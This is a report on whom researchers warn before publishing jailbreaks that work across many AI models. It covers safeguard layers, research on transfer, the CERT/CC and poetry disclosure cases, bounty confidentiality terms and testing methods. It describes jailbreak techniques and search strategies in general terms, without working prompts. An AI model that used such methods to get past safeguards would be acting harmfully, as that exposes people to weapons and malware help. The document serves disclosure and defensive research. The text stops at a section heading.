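# Whom to tell before publishing a jailbreak that works on many AI models

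## What is a jailbreak that works on many models, and why warn anyone before publishing it?

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model to produce output its safeguards are meant to block. For example, a chatbot may refuse to help someone with a chemical weapon, then answer when the same person wraps the request in other text. Some jailbreaks work on only one company's model, but others also work on competitors' models with little or no change. Anyone who finds one that works across companies has to decide which companies, platforms and governments to warn before publishing it.

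Companies layer several safeguards. One is refusal training. After a model has learned language from a huge body of text (pretraining), its developer trains it further on sample conversations and on rankings of better and worse answers, and some of that material teaches it to decline harmful requests. The refusal behavior is then part of the model's parameters, the numbers that training sets. Safety classifiers are separate models that inspect requests and answers and block harmful ones. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a two-stage design in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026): a detector that takes little compute checks every exchange while the model writes, and a second classifier, built from a small Claude model, backs it up. In account monitoring, which is slower, the company looks for suspicious patterns across a customer's conversations and can close the account.

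A jailbreak gets around refusal training by presenting a harmful request in a form that the model doesn't treat as harmful. If a company also runs classifiers, both the request and the answer have to get past them. No single prompt switches off account monitoring, though an attacker who loses one account can often open another. People who download a model and run it themselves get only the refusal training, because whoever operates the service runs the classifiers and monitoring.

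How well these layers hold depends mostly on how much a company has invested in them. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the UK AI Security Institute's attack work, Davies said his team had broken every model it had tried. It broke one model in about 10 minutes with an attack that was already public, but needed over seven hours for another released six months later. He credited the improvement to targeted investment in classifiers and extra training, and saw little sign that models become hard to jailbreak just by getting smarter. Protection also varied by type of request. One model took about five hours to break for requests for help with biological weapons, but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests.

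### Universal across requests, transferable across models

"Universal" has two meanings here, and confusing them leads to warning the wrong people. In the technical literature, a universal jailbreak is usually one that works for a wide range of harmful requests, possibly on a single model. Davies compares it to a recipe that consistently yields accurate harmful information, as opposed to a single toxic output. The other kind, which works on everybody's models, is called "transferable". *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) defines transferability as the ability of a prompt optimized against one model to draw harmful behavior from others, even when their architecture or training data differ.

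A jailbreak can be universal without being transferable, and the reverse. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tested four flagship models in July 2026 for FAR.AI, a non-profit that probes AI safeguards. They ran 1,000 random and 500 expert-guided combinations of mostly public techniques. They counted a combination as universal if its attack success rate (the share of attempts in which a jailbreak gets the blocked output) passed 75% in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. The random search found 63 universal jailbreaks on SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the expert-guided set found 385 and 231. Neither set produced any on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so a jailbreak can be universal on Grok but not on Claude. Conversely, a prompt that gets one forbidden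 answer out of five companies' models would be transferable but hardly universal.

The zeros deserve some caution. The tests left out attacks that adapt to the target's answers, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, mention a universal jailbreak that did get cyberattack help from GPT-5.6 Sol. (Gleave runs FAR.AI and is also an author of the leaderboard.)

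In the best-known demonstration of transfer, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) automatically generated attack strings on small open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) and found that the strings also worked on commercial chatbots. They tested 388 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful if any of their strings worked for that request. The success rate was 86.6% on GPT-3.5, 46.9% on GPT-4, 66.0% on Google's PaLM 2 and 2.1% on Claude 2. They shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing.

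Transfer from small open models to the best-defended commercial ones looks weaker in later work. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that an attack image built on a small open model raised GPT-5's rate of harmful answers only from 24% to 26%, and lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 30% to 20%. The paper attributes this to the commercial models being at least ten times larger than the one used to build the image. *JailBound* (2026) started from Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model by Alibaba, and found the lowest transfer on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, with Gemini between those and the open models. Among open models, average transfer ranged from 24.0% on one of Meta's Llama models to 60.6% on a newer Qwen. Models from the same family as the source weren't always easier to break, though, since the attack transferred better to the smallest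 Llama in the test (50.2%) than to the smallest Qwen (35.5%).

Timm and colleagues expect prompts copied word for word from public sources to work less well, because companies patch widely circulated ones. But the underlying mechanism carries over once someone adapts it into a new prompt. The exact prompt can therefore fail on a competitor's model that still has the weakness.

### Why the same attack works on different models

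Researchers offer roughly three explanations for why one jailbreak can work on many models: the models learn from much the same text, companies teach refusal in much the same way, and some models learn from other models' answers. Only the last is supported by a direct experiment.

Zou and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks transfer better between similar models. They had built their attack on Vicuna, an open model that its developers trained on ChatGPT conversations, and it worked far better on OpenAI's models than on Claude 2. They suggested making similar imitations of Claude and GPT-4 to see whether success rose. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, ran an experiment of this kind on open-weight models. They first compared 20 models from three families using 33 jailbreak strategies on 313 harmful requests. To measure how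 similar two models were, they took 10,000 harmless prompts, noted which prompts each model represented internally as close neighbors, and computed the fraction of all neighbor pairs that the two models shared. Jailbreaks transferred strongly between every highly similar pair of models. They also transferred strongly between some dissimilar models, so a low similarity score doesn't rule out transfer.

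That correlation could have many causes, so they tested the effect of increasing similarity directly. In three pairs of models, they trained one on the other's answers to harmless requests only. Similarity rose (from 0.28 to 0.42 in the largest case), and jailbreaks that worked on the imitator now worked more often on the model it had imitated. The imitated model hadn't changed, and the imitator never saw its answers to harmful requests. This is good evidence that similarity itself causes transfer, at least for open models in the range they used, where the imitated models had 7 to 27 billion parameters. Whether it explains transfer between the largest commercial models is unknown.

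Shared training data does worse as an explanation than one might guess. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, took 25 different mixtures of pretraining text, used three separately pretrained models per mixture, and gave all of them the same safety training, twice each, for 150 models. They then checked how closely any two models agreed on which of 3,212 jailbreak prompts broke them, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement:

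| What the two models share | Agreement |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same data, different runs | 0.811 |
| Different data, different runs | 0.779 |

Sharing a pretraining run adds 0.173, while sharing data adds 0.032. Data explained about half of the variation in how often models broke. But the best attack on one model was also the best on a second model 67% of the time when the two shared a pretraining run, compared with 27% when they shared only data.

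Two things limit this result. The models had at most a billion parameters, which is tiny by commercial standards, and the baseline of 0.779 is itself high. All 150 models had the same architecture and safety training, and the mixtures differed in source, filtering and deduplication, so that baseline could already include a general effect of learning from similar text. Still, the experiment undercuts the inference that two companies using similar data have the same vulnerabilities.

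That leaves refusal training. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) measured the "refusal direction" in four small open models. This is the difference between a model's average internal activity on harmful prompts and on harmless ones. Adding it makes a model refuse harmless requests, and removing it suppresses refusal. They generated 10,000 attack strings per model and found that a string was more likely to transfer if it pushed activity away from the refusal direction. Requests that only weakly triggered the direction were also easier to jailbreak. Similarity in meaning between requests predicted little.

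So these attacks act on refusal, but there is little evidence that they transfer *because* companies train refusal in similar ways. Angell and colleagues measured similarity only on harmless prompts, which suggests that something broader than refusal is involved. Chang and colleagues gave every model the same safety data and still got different weaknesses from different runs. When they used different safety data on three of their base models, the advantage of sharing a run stayed about the same (0.178 against 0.175). *JailBound* explicitly avoids attributing transfer to either family resemblance or shared refusal weaknesses.

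Theory can hint at who else a new jailbreak affects, but finding out requires testing.

### Coordinated disclosure, for one vendor and for many

Suppose someone discovers that a doctored file makes a popular document viewer run an attacker's code. Publishing immediately would give criminals the method while every copy of the viewer is still vulnerable. Staying silent would leave users exposed to anyone who finds the flaw independently, and give the vendor little reason to hurry. The software security field settled on a compromise called coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first tells those who can fix the flaw, then publishes after an agreed time. Until then, those told agree to keep the flaw secret. This period is called the embargo, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave put its customary length at a few months. The vendor writes a patch and users install it, so the details are much less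 useful to an attacker by the time they are published. If several vendors share the flaw, a coordinator can pass the report to all of them, as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute has done since 1988.

The basic reason for a warning carries over to AI, since a powerful jailbreak on social media lets anyone collect dangerous information until the company blocks it. Zou and colleagues published in full after their warning, arguing that handmade jailbreaks were already everywhere and that any dedicated team would find the method anyway. The strength of that argument now depends on the target model. Timm and colleagues estimate that a random search finds a universal jailbreak for about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so publishing another one adds little to what an attacker could buy. If a model takes a government team a day to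 jailbreak, publishing gives attackers something scarce. A jailbreak that works on many models may well add little on some of them and give away something scarce on others.

The rest of the analogy fits less well, because the document viewer has one vendor, while a transferable jailbreak affects several competing companies and the platforms that run their models for customers. Existing reporting channels aren't designed for this. OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programs for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks, but according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the confidentiality agreements leave it unclear whether a participant may tell a second company. Anthropic's newer program for cyber jailbreaks allows this.

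Jailbreaks also can't be patched in the usual sense, because a company can block the reported prompt but the mechanism survives in variants. FAR.AI's 67 techniques alone combine into more than 100 million variants. Google says that fixing such problems takes long-term work across disciplines, and that disclosure programs are the wrong tool. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, pointing to methods that block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. If companies can only block individual prompts, an embargo provides only a short delay, and publishing the mechanism makes the models vulnerable again. Davies's team has worked with both OpenAI and Anthropic to fix attacks it reported, so a warning can at least prompt work on a fix, though he expects attackers to keep coming back with more sophisticated methods.

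Fixing a jailbreak with a stricter classifier also blocks legitimate questions from chemists, nurses and security engineers. Anthropic's two-stage system refuses 0.05% of exchanges in real traffic. Some of those refusals are presumably correct, and the figure is low for this kind of defense, but software patches don't usually turn away customers at all. A company that receives a warning might choose a partial fix to avoid refusing more legitimate users.

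Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't update their copies, however long the embargo lasts. Davies notes that attackers who have the model's parameters can remove its guardrails, so a determined attacker hardly needs the jailbreak. The people exposed are those who run ordinary products on such models, and they may not hear of the flaw until it is public.

The question of when to publish therefore becomes a question of whom to tell first. Each added recipient may be able to protect its own users, but it is also one more place from which the jailbreak could leak while others are still exposed. A company that isn't told in advance learns about the jailbreak on the same day as the attackers.

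## Whom have researchers told so far, and what came back?

Only a few public cases show who heard about a transferable jailbreak before publication. The best documented is *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*, which the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) issued on 25 April 2025 as vulnerability note VU#667211, the center's standard public notice about a flaw. The note lists the affected products, the date CERT/CC contacted each vendor, and any statement the vendor sent back, so outsiders can work out who knew and for how long.

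### One warning to seven companies

David Kuzsmar and Jacob Liddle each reported a jailbreak to CERT/CC. Kuzsmar's worked on ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral's assistant. Liddle's worked on all of these except Meta AI. Each worked with almost the same wording across services, which is why CERT/CC called the weakness systemic. It considered the jailbreaks low in severity on their own, but thought that because they worked on so many services, someone was more likely to use them to get help with weapons, drugs, phishing or malware.

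CERT/CC notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI on 6 March 2025. It notified Meta on 18 March, and X, which it listed as the company behind Grok, on 8 April. With publication on 25 April, the first five companies had 50 days' notice, Meta had 38 and X had 17. CERT/CC gave no reason for the different notification dates. Perhaps nobody had yet confirmed that the jailbreaks worked on Grok and Meta AI, or perhaps finding the right contacts took time.

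For flaws that its own models find in other people's software, Anthropic aims for 90 days, which its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* calls the industry standard. Compared with that, OpenAI got a little over half the usual time and X less than a fifth. The comparison is somewhat unfair to CERT/CC, because an AI company can protect everyone who uses its service at once by changing a filter on its own servers, without waiting for users to install anything. Seventeen days may well be enough to block a reported prompt, but it's probably too short to retrain a model so that variants of the prompt fail too.

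CERT/CC published one vendor statement, which DeepSeek had sent on 27 March, three weeks after the notification. The example DeepSeek received apparently included what looked like the model's internal parameters and its system prompt (the hidden instructions a developer gives a model). DeepSeek replied that the model had made these up and that nothing had leaked. It called the report "a traditional jailbreak attack" rather than a flaw in the system's architecture, and said it would keep improving the model's protection. CERT/CC's vendor section accordingly marks DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by Kuzsmar's jailbreak, even though CERT/CC names DeepSeek among the affected services further up and DeepSeek had agreed that the attack was a jailbreak.

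The contradiction probably comes from using a form designed for software. Security teams ask whether a product has a vulnerability, and a company that doesn't count jailbreaks as vulnerabilities can answer no in good faith. That answer doesn't help anyone find out whether DeepSeek's users are exposed.

CERT/CC marks each of the other six companies as "Unknown" and says it has received no statement from them. Yet elsewhere in the note it writes that various vendors have provided statements and altered their services to prevent the jailbreak. Companies may have replied informally or asked CERT/CC not to publish their statements. Either way, an outside reader can't tell which services changed.

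Microsoft has no vendor entry, although CERT/CC lists Copilot as affected by both jailbreaks. CERT/CC may have told Microsoft without recording it, or may have assumed that warning OpenAI, whose models Copilot has long used, would be enough. If nobody told Microsoft, it learned on the day of publication that two jailbreaks worked on its own product. CERT/CC limited the damage from a missed or late warning by publishing only a short description of each jailbreak and no working prompt.

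### Three cases without a coordinator

In the other known cases the researchers wrote to the companies themselves, and less is known about what happened.

Michael Fire, Lior Rokach and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University found in 2025 that a universal jailbreak still worked on many leading chatbots more than seven months after its discovery. This suggests that the companies hadn't dealt with the technique on their own, though some may not have known about it. The researchers contacted the developers of the affected models and found the responses "underwhelming", Landymore reported in the Futurism article *It's Still Ludicrously Easy to Jailbreak the Strongest AI Models*. Some companies never answered, and others replied that jailbreaks fell outside their bug bounty programs, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Landymore doesn't identify which company gave which answer.

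In November 2025, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues reported in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* that models often answer harmful requests written in verse. The team works at Icaro Lab, an initiative of the Italian company DexAI, and at Sapienza University of Rome. They tried 20 handmade poems on 25 models from nine developers: Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral, Meta, xAI and Moonshot AI. The attack success rate averaged 62%, ranging from 0% on OpenAI's GPT-5 nano to 100% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

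They then put 1,200 standard harmful requests into verse, which raised the average success rate from 8% to 43%. The rate for the verse versions again varied widely by developer. It was 72% on DeepSeek's models, 66% on Google's, 9% on OpenAI's and 5% on Anthropic's.

These figures need some discounting. The three open-weight models that judged the answers were also among the 25 models tested, although people checked a sample of 600 answers. The rubric also counted willing engagement with a harmful request as a failure, even if the answer contained no usable instructions. The paper still describes its numbers as conservative. The differences between developers matter more than the exact figures for deciding whom to warn, and these differences are too large for the judging to explain.

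Between 0% and 10% of the handmade poems worked on each of OpenAI's three GPT-5 models, while 50% worked on one of its two open-weight models and 65% on the other. After a warning, OpenAI could protect users of the GPT-5 models, which it runs itself, but not people with downloaded copies of the other two.

Bisconti and colleagues don't mention in their paper whether they warned anyone, but eWeek's *AI’s Safety Barriers Undermined by Poetic Jailbreaks* reports that they contacted all the companies before publishing. Bisconti said that only Anthropic replied, to say it was reviewing the findings. Meta declined to comment. Euronews (2025) adds that the team chose not to release the poems, noting how easily others could replicate them. But the paper's title reveals the method, so keeping the poems private could protect users only a little, and most of the protection had to come from what the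 companies did with the warning. Nobody has published how much time the companies had between the warning and the paper's publication.

The company that replied also had the models that did best on the 1,200 requests. One reply can't establish a pattern, but this result is what we would expect if the companies that answer are the ones already working on the problem. If so, the companies that most needed the warning would be the least likely to act on it.

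In the last case, Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety research non-profit MATS, found a universal jailbreak in September 2025 while building a tool for something else. He began contacting affected companies that month. In a later test of 23 models from seven developers, the jailbreak got a full harmful answer in 84 to 100% of attempts on the nine most vulnerable. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, he wrote to xAI (now SpaceXAI) in October 2025 at the email address the company gives for problems with its models. He attached screenshots, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply.

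Newer Grok models resisted the same jailbreak much better. SpaceXAI may have acted on the report without telling Barton-Cooper, or it may have strengthened its safeguards for other reasons. So a company's silence is weak evidence that it did nothing, but it leaves the researcher unable to judge when it is safe to publish. Some other developers fixed the weakness, while others kept releasing models that had it. Barton-Cooper has kept the prompt private and shared it with the affected frontier labs he could reach.

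| Case | Companies warned | Notice | Known replies | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT Coordination Center note, April 2025 | Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral, OpenAI, Meta, X | 50 days for the first five, 38 for Meta, 17 for X | Statement from DeepSeek | No entry for Microsoft |
| Ben-Gurion University, 2025 | Developers of the affected models | Not given | Some silent, others called jailbreaks out of scope | Landymore doesn't match companies to replies |
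| Adversarial poetry, November 2025 | All nine developers | Not given | Anthropic was reviewing the findings | No dates, no word of any fix |
| Barton-Cooper's jailbreak, from September 2025 | Frontier labs he could reach, including SpaceXAI | About ten months for SpaceXAI, until August 2026 | Automatic reply from SpaceXAI, fixes by some developers | Labs with no channel or contact |

CERT/CC and the poetry researchers sent sixteen warnings in total, but public accounts describe the content of only two replies. That probably makes the companies look less responsive than they are. A company that fixes a jailbreak under a confidentiality agreement leaves no public trace, and researchers have more reason to write about being ignored than about a smooth exchange. A count like this would miss the work that Davies's team at the UK AI Security Institute has done with OpenAI and Anthropic on fixes.

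None of these accounts mentions warning a hosting platform, a company that runs other developers' models for customers. The researchers saw the problem as one for the companies that had trained the models.

### Companies with nowhere to send a jailbreak report

Zou and colleagues told four companies about their attack in 2023. By 2025, CERT/CC had a list of eight affected services, and the poetry researchers had nine developers to contact. Researchers need a working contact at each company to warn it, and according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier labs that offer a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks.

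Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, they write, exclude jailbreaks and other problems with model output from their vulnerability programs, if they have such programs at all. The programs accept conventional security flaws, such as ways to steal company data or get into another user's account. The exclusion makes some sense, since the engineers who repair a login page usually can't change how a model was trained, but people who find jailbreaks then need somewhere else to report them. The Ben-Gurion researchers ran into this kind of exclusion when they received replies that jailbreaks were out of scope.

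Google considers disclosure programs the wrong tool for jailbreaks and relies on the reporting tools in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried two of them. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but gets no acknowledgement and can't follow what happens next. A user can also file a legal complaint explaining why the content is unlawful in their country, but Google warns on the form that submitting it doesn't guarantee any action. Neither tool has room to describe the method, which Google would need to know to block more than one answer. Google argues that a full fix takes long-term work, but it could still learn from the reports in the meantime.

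Knowing people inside the companies helps only to a degree. Gleave's organization, FAR.AI, tests models before release for several developers, including OpenAI, and he has personal contacts at others. He and Barton-Cooper say that labs listen to FAR.AI but dispute how severe its findings are, set their own timetable for changes and never guarantee that they will act. They also found that reaching the right team often took a personal message to someone on it. Students and most other people who find jailbreaks don't have those contacts.

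Barton-Cooper and Gleave have a stake in this, since both look for jailbreaks professionally and want the labs to fund a new body for handling reports. But their description of Anthropic's terms matches what Anthropic publishes. The one outside assessment they cite is the summer 2026 index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety. It gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+ and SpaceXAI a D-. These grades are only loosely relevant, because the risk assessment category covers far more than how a company handles reports from outsiders.

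Researchers also take a legal risk, because trying to get harmful output from a model usually violates the company's usage policy. Companies protect security researchers with a "safe harbor", a promise not to take legal action over good-faith research, but it may not cover work that the company's vulnerability program excludes. A researcher who wants to warn nine companies has to test all nine companies' models first, and takes this risk with each one.

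### Bounties that require silence

OpenAI and Anthropic read reports from researchers they accept into their bounty programs and may pay the researchers, but they require confidentiality. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), dated 16 March, offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets past Anthropic's classifiers and draws out detailed information related to biological threats. Applicants must sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may then say publicly that the program exists and that they take part in it, but they may not disclose any jailbreak outside the program without Anthropic's express consent, even after Anthropic has fixed it.

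Anthropic makes no exception in these terms for telling another affected company. OpenAI's terms are similar, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who quote the agreement as covering "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications." Either company might well consent if asked. But on a strict reading, a person enrolled in both programs who finds a jailbreak that works on both Claude and ChatGPT would need each company's permission to submit it to the other. Google, which has no comparable program, could be told only if the company that received the report agreed.

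A researcher can get around this by warning everyone else before signing, but only about a jailbreak they have already found. That doesn't help with jailbreaks they find during the program, when Anthropic gives participants free access to a copy of its latest protected model for such testing.

Anthropic gives participants a list of harmful biological questions that a successful jailbreak must get the model to answer, and it has good reason to keep that list and the details of its classifiers private. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that a researcher who publishes too early could help someone cause serious harm. They object to an agreement that never expires and also covers conversations with other companies and governments. They would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and allow them to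 warn governments and other affected labs. Such an agreement would protect nearly everything Anthropic needs to protect.

Some capable people seem to avoid bounty programs. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a user of the forum Hacker News who was interested in OpenAI's bounty for biological jailbreaks of GPT-5.5 but thought the non-disclosure agreement "a lot to ask". Other users complained that participants have no recourse if OpenAI rejects their submissions, and that people outside the program have no responsible way to report jailbreaks. A few forum comments are little evidence of how many researchers opt out, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that many jailbreakers choose to post their findings on X. Anthropic has written that without legitimate, well-paid channels, someone might sell a jailbreak on the black market.

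### Four sets of terms at one company

Anthropic's rules for outsiders vary considerably by program. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), last updated on 14 February, is the most open to researchers reporting flaws to other companies. Anthropic asks anyone who finds a vulnerability that affects several AI services to "submit separate reports to each affected organization", and says it will never try to stop researchers from reporting similar flaws in other services.

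But the policy covers flaws in Anthropic's websites and systems and expressly excludes adversarial testing of its models. Anthropic says it welcomes jailbreak reports and gives an email address for them. It is unclear whether the request for separate reports, or the safe harbor, applies to someone who sends a jailbreak to that address.

Two of the policy's rules are also in tension when a jailbreak works on several companies' models. Researchers may not tell any third party about a vulnerability until Anthropic has given written notice, yet they remain free to report similar vulnerabilities elsewhere. The rules are compatible for a software flaw, because a researcher can tell Google about a bug in Google's login page without revealing anything about Anthropic's. But a researcher who reports a transferable jailbreak to Google sends the same prompt that breaks Claude. The specific permission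 would presumably override the general ban, but a cautious researcher might still wait for written notice, which would delay any fix for the other companies' users.

Anthropic has since reorganized its reporting on HackerOne, a platform that many companies use to run bounties. On 7 May 2026 it closed its older disclosure program there and directed all new reports to its main bug bounty (Anthropic, 2026). The closed program's text had included the request for separate reports, but the bug bounty policy that Anthropic posted the same day does not. Researchers are still free to report similar flaws to other organizations. Jailbreaks remain out of scope and now go to a different email address from the one in the 2025 policy.

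The 2026 program for cyber jailbreaks is much more open. Anthropic set it up after a reported jailbreak led the US government to cut off access to Claude Fable 5 within days of launch. Anthropic reviewed that jailbreak with Amazon and the government. In its announcement, Anthropic invites security researchers to submit potential cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit without a non-disclosure agreement and publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic. Researchers may also report the same jailbreak to other affected companies. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports.

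| Anthropic's channel | Jailbreaks it accepts | Secrecy | Telling another company |
|---|---|---|---|
| General disclosure policy, February 2025 | None in scope, but an email address for them | Until Anthropic gives written notice | Requested for flaws that affect several services |
| Bug bounty, May 2026 | None in scope, but a different email address | Until Anthropic gives written confirmation | Allowed for similar flaws |
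| Biological jailbreak bounty, March 2026 | Universal ones, from accepted applicants | Indefinite, unless Anthropic consents | No exception |
| Cyber jailbreak program, 2026 | Those that work on Fable 5, from anyone | Until both sides have agreed on timing | Allowed |

A researcher with a transferable cyber jailbreak can therefore warn every affected company and still deal openly with Anthropic, while one with a transferable biological jailbreak has to choose between the bounty and the freedom to warn others. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure rather than risk, since Anthropic badly needed a credible cyber process after the government stepped in. They may be right about the timing, but biological jailbreaks also warrant closer guarding because nobody can undo a pathogen's release the way an administrator restores a server from backup. That is a reason to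 control publication, but a weak one for keeping a jailbreak from another company whose model gives out the same information.

### Who decides how serious it is

A company that receives a report also decides how much it matters. Anthropic grades biological jailbreaks against an internal rubric and pays according to "our sole criteria and discretion". Researchers can't check in advance whether a finding will count, or compare two companies' verdicts on the same jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that labs have an incentive to grade findings low, since they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. The label a company chooses can also affect how it is listed. DeepSeek told CERT/CC that the report described a traditional jailbreak, and was listed as not affected.

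Anthropic has published a draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Anthropic worked on it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic scores a jailbreak on four questions: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily an attacker could find it. The sum of the scores gives a level from 0 to 4, which Anthropic can raise at its discretion but not lower.

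The draft suits transferable jailbreaks poorly in two ways. None of its four questions covers how many companies' models a jailbreak works on, so one that breaks Claude alone can get the same score as one that breaks Claude, Gemini and Grok. The question about how easily an attacker could find the technique also gives a score of zero if a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential, and the full score if it is already public. This makes sense as a measure of immediate danger, but a researcher who reports a jailbreak quietly may get a lower severity rating than one who posts the same jailbreak online, and severity presumably affects how fast a company responds.

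Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest another reason for silence, the fear of lawsuits. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a company that documents the risks of its models may create evidence of negligence for future plaintiffs. A detailed reply to a jailbreak report would be such a document, and a statement in a CERT/CC note would be a public one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave see a sign that liability worries the labs in OpenAI's April 2026 testimony for a bill to limit liability for mass harm from frontier AI, a position OpenAI later walked back. But they don't cite a case in which a company ignored a report for this reason, and an understaffed safety team would also leave reports unanswered.

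### One report for every company

Some of these obstacles disappear if a researcher has to submit only once. The larger labs can already share jailbreaks with one another through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but from Barton-Cooper and Gleave's description, outside researchers apparently can't submit to that exchange directly. In July 2026 a group from six American universities, including MIT and Stanford, released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends a report on an AI system directly into CERT/CC's process, so the researcher doesn't need a personal contact at each company.

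Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the project early-stage and note that it relies on labs choosing to engage, so how much it would improve on the cases so far depends on the companies. In VU#667211, CERT/CC warned seven companies without asking Kuzsmar or Liddle to find a contact at any of them, whereas the poetry team and Barton-Cooper had to find their own contacts. But CERT/CC published only one company's reply and recorded no warning to Microsoft.

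## How can a researcher find out which models are affected?

A researcher has to test a new jailbreak on a range of models to find out which ones it affects. CERT/CC knew which companies to warn in 2025 because somebody had tried the two jailbreaks on a series of chatbots and seen where they worked. For a test like this, a researcher chooses the models, fixes a set of requests and a rule for grading the answers, repeats each attempt, and sorts the models into affected, not affected and untested. A mistake at any of these steps can change who gets a warning.

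### Choosing models, requests and a grading rule

For example, *Investigating LLM Jailbreaking of Popular Generative AI Web Products*, by security company Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, tested 17 chatbots and writing tools from venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz's top-50 list of AI web products. The team left each product on its default model, as a typical user would. For each of eight goals, such as getting malware or private data, it used eight known kinds of jailbreak, wrote five prompts of each kind and ran each prompt five times. It graded the answers by hand. As of November 2024, each of the 17 products was vulnerable to some of the jailbreaks.

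Unit 42 tested finished products, so its results include the effect of any filters the companies had added. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) complain that most AI testing covers the model but neglects the system around it.

The result depends partly on which requests the researcher tests. Davies's team took far longer to jailbreak one model for requests about biological weapons than for other harmful requests. The time also varied across companies' latest models, from about 30 minutes to five hours. A test that uses only biological questions can miss a company whose model readily writes malware, while a test that uses only mild requests will put nearly every company on the list. The researcher needs both kinds and must use the same set for every model.

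The researcher should also send each request to the model without the jailbreak. Otherwise, the image attack on GPT-5 would look moderately successful, even though it barely raised the rate of harmful answers.

Grading errors can be larger than the differences a researcher is trying to measure. Angell and colleagues warn that weak automatic graders often count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even if it contains nothing harmful. In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, an automatic grader put the average success rate at 53%, but the estimate fell to 28% after a check against human labels. Human graders also disagree with each other. Two of the researchers separately labeled the same 1,200 answers as refusals or not, and their agreement was 0.65 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

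Angell and colleagues collect ten answers per prompt, score each from 0 to 1 by how harmful and helpful it is, and record the average and highest scores. The highest score matters more when deciding whom to warn, because an attacker can keep asking until one answer works. Since graders often make mistakes, a person should read the highest-scoring answer before adding the company to the list.

### Why a failed test proves little

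One confirmed success shows that a model is affected, but failures are much weaker evidence that it is not. If a jailbreak works with probability p on each attempt, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the highest success rate consistent with n straight failures at 95% confidence.

| Failures in a row | Highest true success rate that still fits |
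|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

A jailbreak that fails in all 20 attempts on a model could still work 14% of the time, in which case an attacker would need about seven tries on average. When one of Unit 42's prompts failed all five of its runs on a product, its true success rate there could still have been 45%. Calling a model "not affected" is therefore misleading without stating the number of attempts.

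Trying several versions of a jailbreak can also reveal affected models that a single version would miss. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a contest that year in which almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models acting as agents, which use tools on a user's behalf. A single query from a curated set of successful attacks made models break their rules in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, and with ten queries most models came close to 100%. The set held over 100 attacks per scenario, so the extra queries were probably new prompts.

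The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, which isn't always true. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), a study of a guessing game, describes a filter at the Chinese developer Moonshot AI that rejected ordinary encyclopedia text. The filter blocked ten identical requests in a row after letting through two earlier requests with the same prompt. Twenty attempts within an hour may therefore reveal less than twenty spread over a week.

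That study was designed to find the passages that triggered the filter, so it counted a passage as blocked after one block, but as allowed only after three passes in a row. Someone testing a jailbreak needs the reverse rule, counting a model as affected after one success, but as unaffected only after far more than three failures.

### The same model at different companies

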